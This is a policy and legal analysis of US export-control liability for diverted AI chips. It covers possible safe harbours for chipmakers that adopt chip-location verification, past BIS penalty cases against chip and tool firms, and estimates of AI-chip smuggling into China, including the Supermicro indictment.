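# Export-diversion penalties and safe harbours for chipmakers that adopt verification features

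## When a company is liable for a diverted chip

The United States restricts exports of the processors that train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company needs a BIS licence to send a restricted chip to a restricted country or customer. If it ships without one, BIS can fine the company or bar it from exporting.

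Some chips reach forbidden buyers through diversion, the movement of an exported item to a country, buyer or use that its authorisation does not cover. Typically, a firm in a permitted country orders servers, takes delivery and sends them on. Sellers usually can't track a chip after they sell it, so engineers have proposed verification features, which are hardware, firmware or software that provide evidence of a chip's location or status after sale. These features cost money and may reveal that a chipmaker's own customers have diverted chips. A government that wants them can order chipmakers to install them or offer an incentive, such as a safe harbour, a rule that removes or limits liability for a firm that meets stated conditions. The value of a safe harbour depends on what the chipmaker stands to lose without it, and under present law a chipmaker often stands to lose nothing over a chip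 that a customer has resold.

### Which shipments need a licence

The EAR cover three kinds of movement. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the user or the use within one foreign country. The EAR can also cover chips made abroad. A chip made in Taiwan with American software or technology can count as a "foreign direct product", and whoever ships it may then need the same permission as an exporter in California.

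Sellers need a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, including Hong Kong, and to the other countries under a US arms embargo, which BIS calls Country Group D:5. They also need one for Macau and for two further groups of countries that BIS lists on national-security and missile-proliferation grounds. Since November 2023 they have also needed a licence to sell to a buyer anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Selling to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore requires a licence. BIS's earlier decision not to enforce a different rule, the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, had left some sellers' obligations unclear. BIS restated the headquarters rule in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) summarises.

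Exporters can sometimes get a licence for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule issued in January, moved applications for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that applicants must screen their customers and have the chips independently tested in the United States, among other conditions.

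The newest licence requirement took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added it for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Sales to customers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports them.

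The same rule also covers computing power that customers rent over the internet. BIS had not previously treated remote use of a chip as an export, a position that Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces to a 2009 advisory opinion. A seller now needs a licence, wherever the data centre is, if it knows the chips will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed, or very roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the control also applies to a data centre that takes on such customers later, even if its operator had no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already serving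 such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

A further rule would extend end-user controls to affiliates of certain listed firms, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). These controls include those of the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to whom specified exports need a licence.

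### One order, four companies

Suppose a California chipmaker designs an AI chip and has a foundry in Taiwan fabricate it. The chipmaker sells the chips to a California server maker, which builds them into servers and ships $40 million worth to a data-centre company in Malaysia. Two months later the servers are running in Shenzhen. Who has broken a rule?

The foundry is probably not liable for a diverted chip. It must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status or the foundry can overcome the presumption in another way. The November rule removed several of those other ways for designers in restricted places. But a foundry that sends an American designer's chips to California is not sending them to a forbidden destination.

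The chipmaker, when it sells to the server maker, exports nothing. Both firms are in California.

The server maker is the exporter, and the rule that matters most to it is General Prohibition One, the first of ten in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*. It forbids exporting a controlled item to a country for which that item needs a licence, unless the exporter has the licence or qualifies for an exception. Whether a shipment breaks the rule depends on what the item is and where it is going, regardless of the exporter's state of mind. The general clause of the Bureau's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, under which no person may do what the EAR prohibit, also applies regardless of state of mind. Lawyers call this strict liability, which means a firm is liable for a breach even if it did not know of it and was not careless. If the server maker ships to its Malaysian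 customer in December 2026 without a licence because nobody in the shipping department has read the new rule, it has committed a violation.

Suppose instead that the server maker has a licence, or that it shipped in October, when sales to a genuinely Malaysian buyer didn't need one. The obvious violator is then the Malaysian company, which reexported the servers to China without permission. BIS can pursue that company, but a shell firm may have no assets or office left by the time investigators look for it.

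Even here, the server maker could be liable, because the EAR define the destination as the country of *ultimate* destination. If the buyer planned from the start to send the goods to Shenzhen, then on a literal reading the server maker could have exported to China without a licence, and its good faith would be no defence to the charge. Good faith would probably still determine the outcome, because under its penalty guidelines BIS often closes cases of honest mistake or simple carelessness with a warning letter or no action.

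The chipmaker is one sale further removed from the export. Because it was not the exporter, BIS would have to show that it caused or aided the violation, or that it sold the chips knowing that a violation would follow. The clause on causing and aiding does not expressly require knowledge, so BIS might try to apply it to a careless supplier. The argument that the chipmaker caused the violation would be weak, because it made an ordinary sale to a reputable server maker and two other companies then made independent decisions.

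Chris Miller, a Tufts University researcher who studies the chip industry, found the same gap in the market for chipmaking tools. Some tool firms did not know where their machines were after several resales. Miller said in Export Compliance Daily's *Regulators Could Mandate Location Tracking for Certain Chip Exports, Expert Says* that they had little incentive to find out, because by then "they often face no direct legal liability".

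A chipmaker's liability therefore depends a good deal on its sales channel. If it sells directly to the Malaysian company, it is the exporter, and everything that applies to the server maker also applies to it.

### Knowledge, red flags and self-blinding

Other prohibitions depend on what a company knew. General Prohibition Five forbids a firm from knowingly shipping to a prohibited end user or for a prohibited end use. The new data-centre control also depends on knowledge. General Prohibition Ten is broader than either and is the most likely to apply to a chipmaker that has exported nothing.

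General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from selling, financing, transporting, storing, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with it. The rule covers past violations as well as future ones. A chipmaker breaks it by selling to a server maker whose customer it knows to be a front, or by selling chips innocently, learning a year later that they are in Shenzhen, and continuing to service them.

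What counts as servicing a chip is in dispute. In May 2025, BIS issued a warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, which it believes Chinese firms probably produced in violation of the EAR. BIS officials have told industry groups that a company services such a chip if it provides software updates that support the chip's use. In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025), Peter Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, called the legal basis for this broad reading unclear, since a firm that works on surrounding products is arguably not dealing in the illegal item at all. A chipmaker that sends new firmware to its own diverted chip would find that argument harder to make.

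"Knowledge" in the EAR includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness if a firm consciously disregards facts it has or wilfully avoids learning them. BIS can also give companies knowledge by publishing information. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in breach of the rules. From then on, as Lichtenbaum points out, any company that serviced a listed aircraft met the knowledge test. The Huawei warning worked the same way. By the same logic, BIS could publish the serial numbers of diverted servers.

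For everyday trade, BIS sets out what it expects of sellers in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, a supplement to the EAR. A seller may generally rely on what a customer says about itself unless there is a warning sign, or red flag, or another rule imposes a specific duty. If there is a red flag, the seller must inquire and hold the transaction until it has a satisfactory explanation. According to Morrison Foerster, typical red flags in the AI-chip trade include a customer with no history in the business, a freight forwarder listed as the final user, payment from a company not named in the paperwork, and a request to relabel the boxes. BIS guidance of May 2025 added a check on whether the customer's site has the power and cooling to run what it has ordered. Since November 2026, chip exporters, foundries and data centres have also had to investigate who owns or controls their customers to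 comply with the new data-centre control, even without a red flag.

The guidance also warns against self-blinding, which means avoiding bad news in order to deny knowing about it. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren relied on that passage in a letter to the commerce secretary, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in March. They argued that Nvidia's monitoring of its Southeast Asian partners might be "grossly inadequate", and wrote that self-blinding does not insulate a company from liability and that BIS would treat it as an aggravating factor. Their statement of the law is sound, but it does not establish that Nvidia blinded itself, because only deliberate avoidance, and not weak monitoring, supports an inference of knowledge.

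A chipmaker that never builds a verification feature has not cut off a flow of information, because none existed. BIS's penalty guidelines similarly distinguish an arrangement that a firm designed to keep itself from knowing from one that it adopted for legitimate reasons and that happened to leave it uninformed. But if a chipmaker builds the feature and a chip sold to Malaysia returns a reading that places it in southern China, the company has a dated record of a red flag. It can investigate, or it can disregard the reading and risk BIS treating that as knowledge. Under the present rules, a verification feature can therefore create liability for a company that would otherwise have none.

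### What a violation costs

For each violation, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to $374,474 (eCFR, *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar amount was set in 2025 and still applies. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) reports that the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the October 2025 price index needed to calculate it.

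The fixed sum hardly matters for AI servers, because twice the transaction value exceeds it once an order passes about $187,000. The maximum penalty on the $40 million Malaysian order is $80 million, and a series of such orders can push the total for a firm like the tool maker Applied Materials into the hundreds of millions. When a case settles early, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction. If the firm contests the case before an administrative law judge, BIS may bring every charge the facts support.

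Losing its export privileges may hurt a company more than a fine. BIS can issue a denial order, which revokes the company's licences and restricts other people from dealing with it in items subject to the EAR. A broad order would threaten the whole business of a chipmaker with most of its customers abroad. BIS can also write a narrower order, or suspend one on condition that the firm reforms its compliance.

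For criminal liability, the Justice Department has to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, meaning that it intended to do something unlawful. Knowing that a shipment would probably be diverted is not enough. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years.

BIS has wide discretion within the civil ceiling, and its *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* describes how it uses that discretion. Wilfulness, concealment, the involvement of senior managers and harm to national security raise a penalty, while prompt corrective action lowers it. A compliance programme can count in a firm's favour, depending on whether it was adequate for the firm's risks and whether it uncovered the problem, but if the programme finds a significant violation and the firm does not disclose it, that counts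 against the firm. Since September 2024, BIS has also tied penalties more directly to the value of the transaction, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Encourage Self-Disclosures*.

The present system comes closest to rewarding candour through voluntary self-disclosure, in which a firm itself reports a possible violation to BIS. The firm receives mitigation only if it reports before the government has learned substantially the same facts from another source and opened an inquiry. Senior management must have authorised the disclosure, and the full account of a significant violation is due within 180 days. Deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant violation is an aggravating factor.

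The reward for disclosure is still uncertain. BIS alone decides how much weight a disclosure gets, and it can still refer the matter to prosecutors. The Justice Department has become more generous, according to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* (2026). Since March 2026, a company that discloses, cooperates fully and fixes the problem can presume that prosecutors will decline the case, where previously it could expect a non-prosecution agreement. BIS still fines firms that come forward, as it did with Exyte, a builder of chip plants. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke concluded that disclosure will not spare a company with serious compliance weaknesses when the case involves semiconductors or the Entity List. It also warned that more aggressive treatment could persuade companies to handle such matters internally.

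Self-disclosure also covers only a firm's own violations, and the chipmaker in the Malaysian example has none to disclose. Under the EAR, anyone who learns of someone else's violation "may" report it, and the regulations state that failing to do so is not itself an offence. Unless a licence condition or another rule requires it to report, a chipmaker that discovers a customer's diversion can stop dealing in the diverted chips and tell nobody.

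### Four forms of safe harbour

A verifiable chip is one sold with a working verification feature. The feature lets the maker, or someone the maker appoints, obtain evidence of the chip's location after the sale, for example by timing the chip's signed replies to a trusted server. A safe harbour for companies that sell such chips could take any of four legal forms, each similar to something in the existing rules.

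An exemption is the most generous kind of safe harbour, because a firm that meets its conditions commits no violation. Licence exceptions already work this way for General Prohibition One, since an exporter that satisfies every term may ship without a licence. An exemption for verifiable chips might let the server maker send them to Malaysia without applying for a licence, much as it can now do for customers with an American parent.

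With an affirmative defence, the conduct still counts as a violation, but the company escapes liability if it can prove that it met the defence's conditions. It may lose if its records are incomplete or if the feature was working on only 90% of the chips. In its penalty guidelines, BIS already invites firms in settlement talks to show that they have an affirmative defence, but the guidelines do not provide one for verification.

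A rebuttable presumption treats a fact as true until someone disproves it, which puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. The foundry rule contains one that works against the company, since the foundry must treat a chip as restricted until it can show otherwise. A safe harbour would work in the company's favour. BIS would presume that the maker of a verifiable chip did not know of a diversion, and would need evidence, such as a location alert that the company ignored, to prove that it did. This would help companies under the knowledge-based prohibitions, but not under General Prohibition One, where an exporter's ignorance is no defence.

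A penalty reduction lowers the amount a company pays without changing whether it committed a violation or who has to prove it. BIS can already reduce penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. It could do the same for companies that adopt verification features by amending its own penalty guidelines, as it did for self-disclosure in Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). The company would risk a future enforcement office weighing verification differently. The current guidelines don't give anyone a right to particular settlement terms.

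Any of the four would have to deal with General Prohibition Ten, because it is the source of a verifying chipmaker's new exposure. No licence exceptions currently apply to it. A safe harbour that covered only the original sale would leave the chipmaker exposed once the chip reported back.

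## Penalties on chip and tool firms since 2023

Since 2023 BIS has fined at least six companies in or near the chip industry. The three most expensive cases, against Seagate, Applied Materials and Cadence, cost the firms about $693 million in total. In all six cases, the company itself supplied the forbidden buyer, sometimes through an intermediary. None of the fines was for resale by an independent customer.

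### Sales to buyers the firms had identified

In August 2020 BIS widened its foreign direct product rule to cover many more goods sold to the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei. Only three companies could make hard drives. Two publicly stopped selling them to Huawei, but the third, Seagate, announced that it would continue. Over the next 13 months, according to BIS (2023), Seagate supplied Huawei with about 7.4 million drives worth $1.105 billion and extended it more than $1 billion in credit. BIS counted 429 violations. The Huawei rule applies only if the seller knows that Huawei is a party to the deal, and Seagate could hardly have disputed that it knew.

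Seagate's penalty was $300 million, about 27% of the value of the drives. BIS estimated that this was more than twice the company's net profit on the sales. BIS also required several years of audits and imposed a suspended five-year denial order. It mentioned no credit for disclosure or cooperation when it announced the settlement.

Applied Materials planned a more elaborate route. The company makes ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. It used to build the core of each machine in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and ship it directly to the customer. SMIC, China's leading foundry, was a large customer. In spring 2020, expecting that the US government might restrict sales to SMIC, Applied began to plan what it called a "dual-build" process. Workers in Gloucester would start each machine, and a subsidiary in South Korea would finish it,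 test it and send it to China.

Applied made its last unlicensed direct shipment to SMIC on 21 September 2020. Four days later BIS notified it in writing that such shipments now needed a licence, and the next day a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December. The company sought licences to keep shipping from Gloucester but was unwilling to wait for them. Its implanter business with SMIC was worth $112 million to $150 million a year, according to internal documents in BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, and foreign competitors were offering to deliver at once. Between March 2021 and June 2022 Applied sent SMIC the equipment for 54 implanters through Korea, worth about $118.5 million. BIS also charged two attempted shipments of $3.9 million each, bringing the total to 56 violations and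 about $126 million.

Applied argued that the implanters had become Korean products. Its trade-compliance group borrowed a test from customs law, which assigns a product's origin to the country where it last underwent a "substantial transformation". The group reasoned that if the work in Korea met that test, the implanters were foreign-made, and the EAR would not cover them as long as controlled American content stayed below a threshold, usually 25%. The group drew up a checklist that gave heavy weight to the hours of labour in Korea.

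BIS rejected the argument because the EAR contain no such test. Workers had begun building each machine in Massachusetts to fill an order from SMIC, and nearly all the parts needed to finish it, including foreign ones, had also come from Gloucester. The implanters were therefore still American goods when they left Korea, so the 25% question did not arise. BIS's reasoning covers cases in which the overseas plant adds little or nothing obtained outside the United States. A company that buys more of its parts abroad can't be sure whether the same reasoning applies, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff thought the case raised significant questions about goods assembled overseas.

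Applied Materials' penalty was $252.5 million, exactly twice the value of the goods and the most the statute allows (BIS 2026), so it included no reduction for mitigating factors. In *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter saw evidence of active evasion in the order, but BIS repeatedly described the company's view of the law as a misunderstanding. By that description, Applied paid the maximum for a legal mistake, though one that senior executives had pressed hard to act on. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own inquiries without action.

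Applied must also complete two audits of its exports of chipmaking equipment to China, covering 2026 and 2027. BIS imposed a three-year denial order but suspended it, and can activate it and revoke Applied's existing licences if the company fails to pay or to deliver the audits. Applied earned about 90% of its revenue abroad at the time of the violations.

Bosch, the German engineering company, settled in June 2026. Two of its subsidiaries had sold Huawei about $72.4 million of sensor chips and automotive software over four years, in 109 violations of the rule under which Seagate was penalised. Bosch knew the buyer was Huawei, but according to BIS's *Order Relating to Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026), a compliance employee in Germany had confused the Huawei rule, which depends on the equipment used to make a product, with the 25% test, which depends on what the product contains. The employee told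 the sensor business that the Huawei rule did not affect it.

Several suppliers tried to correct the error. One wrote in September 2020 that Bosch should assume its products were covered. Another asked Bosch in February 2021 to certify that it would not use the supplier's machines to make parts for Huawei, and Bosch staff signed the certification. In June 2023 a prospective supplier described the Seagate penalty in an email. Bosch kept selling to Huawei for another 15 months.

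Bosch eventually disclosed the violations itself and cooperated, and BIS set the penalty at $36.2 million, half the value of the goods. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) declined to prosecute. Bosch agreed to give up its profits from the sales, of which it pays about $3.6 million, and BIS deducted roughly the same amount from its penalty. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considered the penalty significant for mistakes that were not wilful.

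The American foundry GlobalFoundries sent 74 shipments worth $17.1 million to a company on the Entity List because of a data-entry error. In early 2020, a Chinese customer told it to send finished wafers to SJ Semiconductor, a firm in China that packages chips. This was lawful until BIS put SJ on the Entity List that December. GlobalFoundries' software checked the "ship to" party on every order against the government's lists, but someone had entered the customer's name in that field instead of SJ's. The software therefore passed the shipments, even though, as BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) notes, SJ's name and address appeared in the address field each time. The same software blocked a second customer's shipments to SJ, for which the details were correct, until that customer obtained a licence.

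BIS charged GlobalFoundries under the general clause, which does not require knowledge of a violation. The penalty was $500,000, about 3% of the value of the shipments. BIS (2024) said it had reduced the penalty significantly because the firm disclosed the violations itself, cooperated and took remedial steps. Exyte, the plant builder, also disclosed its violations. BIS fined it $1.5 million for delivering goods to a customer on the Entity List through a local distributor in China.

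### Cadence and its front customer

Cadence sells software and hardware for designing chips. In February 2015 the US government put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List. The university answers to the Central Military Commission and had used American parts in supercomputers that US officials linked to nuclear-weapons work. Cadence's export control officer told staff by email the same day that sales to the university would need a licence. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center, or CSCC, which was the university under another name.

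BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* shows that CSCC's link to the university was poorly hidden. Cadence's database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which does not exist, while the university's campus includes 54 Deya Road. Sales staff sent CSCC's paperwork to university email addresses, and engineers installed its equipment on the campus. In 2020 a credit manager reported that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague could find nothing in Chinese either. A finance executive suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, and $15.6 million in further exports followed.

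Some of the Chinese staff also hid the connection from Cadence's compliance team. The head of sales in China told colleagues to use the name CSCC in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

BIS charged Cadence over 56 sales and loans to CSCC, worth $45.3 million, alleging that Cadence had "reason to know" who the customer was. It added three charges, which did not depend on what Cadence knew, over software that Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron had downloaded after BIS listed them.

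The remaining two charges came under General Prohibition Ten, the rule against dealing in goods known to be connected with a violation. In September 2020 Cadence's lawyers in the United States found the link to the university and froze CSCC's account. Cadence then agreed to reassign CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that shared staff with CSCC, and transferred software and chip designs to Phytium. BIS treated the transfer as a new violation and an abandoned plan to move the hardware as an attempted violation.

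These two charges matter to a chipmaker whose verification feature reveals a diversion because they concern what Cadence did after the discovery. If Cadence had frozen the account and stopped there, the charges would have had no basis.

Cadence agreed to pay a civil penalty of $95.3 million, plead guilty to conspiracy, and pay nearly $118 million in criminal penalties, including forfeiture. BIS and the Justice Department each credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the total was just over $140.6 million, or 3.1 times the value of the sales to CSCC. Cadence had not disclosed the conduct to prosecutors. It received partial credit for cooperation because it had not volunteered relevant communications or arranged interviews with certain employees in China. Its criminal fine was 20% below the statutory maximum.

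### TSMC and the chips in Huawei's processor

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips, may have unknowingly supplied a customer acting as a front. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a TSMC die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC had not been working for Huawei, but the die matched one it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery.

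Huawei reportedly gave its design to Sophgo, which submitted it to TSMC as its own order, according to TechSpot. TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) cites analysts who estimate that nearly 3 million chips matched the design. The government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

Reuters reported in April 2025, citing two unnamed people, that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more; Claims Journal carried the report as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Given the cap on penalties, a fine of that size implies sales of at least about $500 million. BIS has published no charges, so its legal theory is unknown. If BIS relied on the Huawei rule, it would have to show that TSMC had knowledge, in the EAR's broad sense, of Huawei's part in the deal. The evidence would then be any warning signs in Sophgo's order at the time.

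The investigation of TSMC appears to be unresolved. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), its list of press releases, shows no penalty on TSMC between July 2025 and early December 2026. TSMC cannot have reached a billion-dollar settlement before July 2025 either, because BIS described the Applied Materials penalty in February 2026 as its second-highest ever, and Seagate's was already higher. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) announced a further $100 billion of American investment by TSMC, bringing the total to $265 billion. Nobody has shown that the investment affected the investigation, but it gives the department a reason to want good relations with the company.

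### How the amounts compare

Seagate's conduct was the most brazen of the group, yet it paid a much smaller share of the value of its transactions than Applied Materials or Bosch did. This is probably partly because Seagate settled before BIS tied penalties more closely to transaction value. After that change, Applied paid exactly twice the value and Bosch exactly half. Seagate would have owed about $552 million at Bosch's rate and $2.2 billion at Applied's. The Seagate ratio is therefore a poor guide to a company's exposure today.

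Voluntary disclosure seems to reduce penalties considerably. GlobalFoundries and Bosch both disclosed their violations and paid 3% and 50% of the value of the transactions, respectively. These are probably among the harsher outcomes, since BIS seldom fines a company in a case that began with the company's own disclosure, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. Because both companies disclosed, disclosure can't explain the gap between their penalties. Their conduct also differed, as GlobalFoundries had made a data-entry error, while Bosch had disregarded warnings for years.

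The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) says that export-control penalties have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Eighteen times the penalty BIS imposed on Seagate under Biden would be $5.4 billion, but the four BIS penalties described here from 2025 and 2026 total about $385 million. The departments may have been comparing averages or some other measure, but they did not say which.

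### What location reporting would have changed

Suppose every product in these cases could have reported its location to the company that sold it. The table sorts the cases by how the goods reached the forbidden buyer. The ratio compares what the firm paid with the value of the goods.

| Firm | Route to the forbidden buyer | Paid (ratio to value) | Would location reports have prevented or exposed it? |
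|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Firm's own sale | $300 million (0.27) | No. Seagate had announced that it would keep selling to Huawei. |
| Applied Materials | Firm's own sale, through its Korean subsidiary | $252.5 million (2.0) | Not prevented. Reports sent to BIS might have exposed the route. |
| Cadence | Front customer | $140.6 million, civil and criminal (3.1) | Probably neither. Staff had already visited the site. |
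| Bosch | Firm's own sale | $36.2 million (0.5) | No. Bosch knew the buyer and misread the rule. |
| Exyte | Firm's own sale, delivered by a distributor | $1.5 million | Probably not. The listed company was the intended recipient. |
| GlobalFoundries | Firm's own shipment to a customer's packager | $0.5 million (0.03) | No. The address was on file, and bare wafers cannot report. |
| TSMC (under investigation) | Front customer, as reported | Nothing so far | No. Huawei reportedly supplied the design. |
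| None | Resale by a third party | None | This is the case that location reporting is meant for. |

The largest penalties concern conduct that a location feature would not have stopped, because Seagate, Applied and Bosch sent goods where they meant to send them. Applied's export software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block by hand whenever an order passed their checklist. A location alert would have gone to the same staff, who believed the sales were legal.

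Whether a verification feature would have exposed the conduct depends on who receives its reports. If BIS had been receiving them, it might have noticed in 2021 that an implanter whose parts had been shipped from Massachusetts to Korea was operating in Shanghai. BIS would have had to match individual machines to licences, because SMIC already owned many Applied tools that it had bought lawfully. Most of the benefit would have come from reporting to the government, but a chipmaker can adopt a verification feature without agreeing to such reporting.

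Cadence comes closest to being an exception, because its Chinese staff were withholding information from the compliance team and a location report sent by the hardware itself would have bypassed them. The report would have had to identify the specific campus, since CSCC was openly a Chinese customer and the team would have learned nothing from a reading that only placed the hardware in China. The hardware would also have needed a connection, and one technician had reported that the site had no internet access "because" it was "military related with very strict rules".

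In the TSMC case, the verification feature would have had to be part of the chip's design. If the reports about Sophgo are right, Huawei supplied that design and had no reason to include a component that would expose it. Even a working feature would have shown only that the chips were in China, where Sophgo was based. A foundry's best chance of catching such an order is before production, when BIS's due-diligence rule for foundries now applies.

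These cases are much weaker evidence of how often chips are diverted. BIS can fine a company only for a violation that it has discovered and can attribute to that company, so third-party resale could be common without appearing in a list of corporate penalties. Also, none of the six fined companies was selling AI processors.

In cases involving AI processors, investigators have tended to start with the buyer. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the firm. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. In their November 2026 statement, the two departments named Megaspeed as the subject of a criminal investigation but did not accuse Nvidia of a violation.

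## Smuggled AI chips: who has been charged and who has not

As far as its published actions show, BIS has not penalised any chipmaker for AI chips that other people resold in China. Such resale happens on a large scale, and American prosecutors have charged brokers, front-company owners and employees who allegedly organised it. The companies that made and sold the hardware have mostly appeared in these cases as deceived suppliers.

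### How many chips reach China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that come to light. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of Chinese sellers by a range of plausible yearly sales per seller, drawing both from press investigations. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and Grunewald and Fist called the listings data patchy and probably unreliable.

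*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" of smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit measures computing power, so a newer chip counts as more than one H100. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach these figures. For the first, it listed every publicly alleged diversion, discounted the total for claims that might be false and chips that might not have arrived, and scaled up the result to account for unnoticed smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it estimated sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each sold, as Grunewald and Fist did, and got about 700,000. The final estimate is an average of the two, weighted towards the first.

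The two figures roughly agree, but this only modestly supports either one, because both depend on guesses about how much diversion goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power is detected. It based its central guess of 25% partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it acknowledged that the evidence doesn't show which end of the range is right.

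Two cases also account for nearly 90% of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list of documented smuggling. About 141,000 come from the Supermicro prosecution and 111,000 from the investigation of Megaspeed, and the allegations in both cases have yet to be tested at trial. To allow for this, Epoch AI assumed in its model that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between zero and 50,000 of the Megaspeed chips did.

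Paper records also suggest smuggling, though in much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and smugglers have good reason to leave them out.

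Customs totals suggest that smuggling extends beyond the cases charged. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but customs offices also classify the same goods differently, and the totals don't show which servers held restricted chips.

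At the prices in the Supermicro case, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $12 billion. BIS can't attribute most of them to a liable seller. If it could attribute all of them, the maximum civil penalties, at twice the chips' value, would exceed $20 billion.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Supermicro, a California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

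According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for their own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer from there. The buyer then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly forged documents so that Supermicro would approve the orders.

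The buyer purchased about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that most of them ended up in China. The department gave a figure only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went there, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

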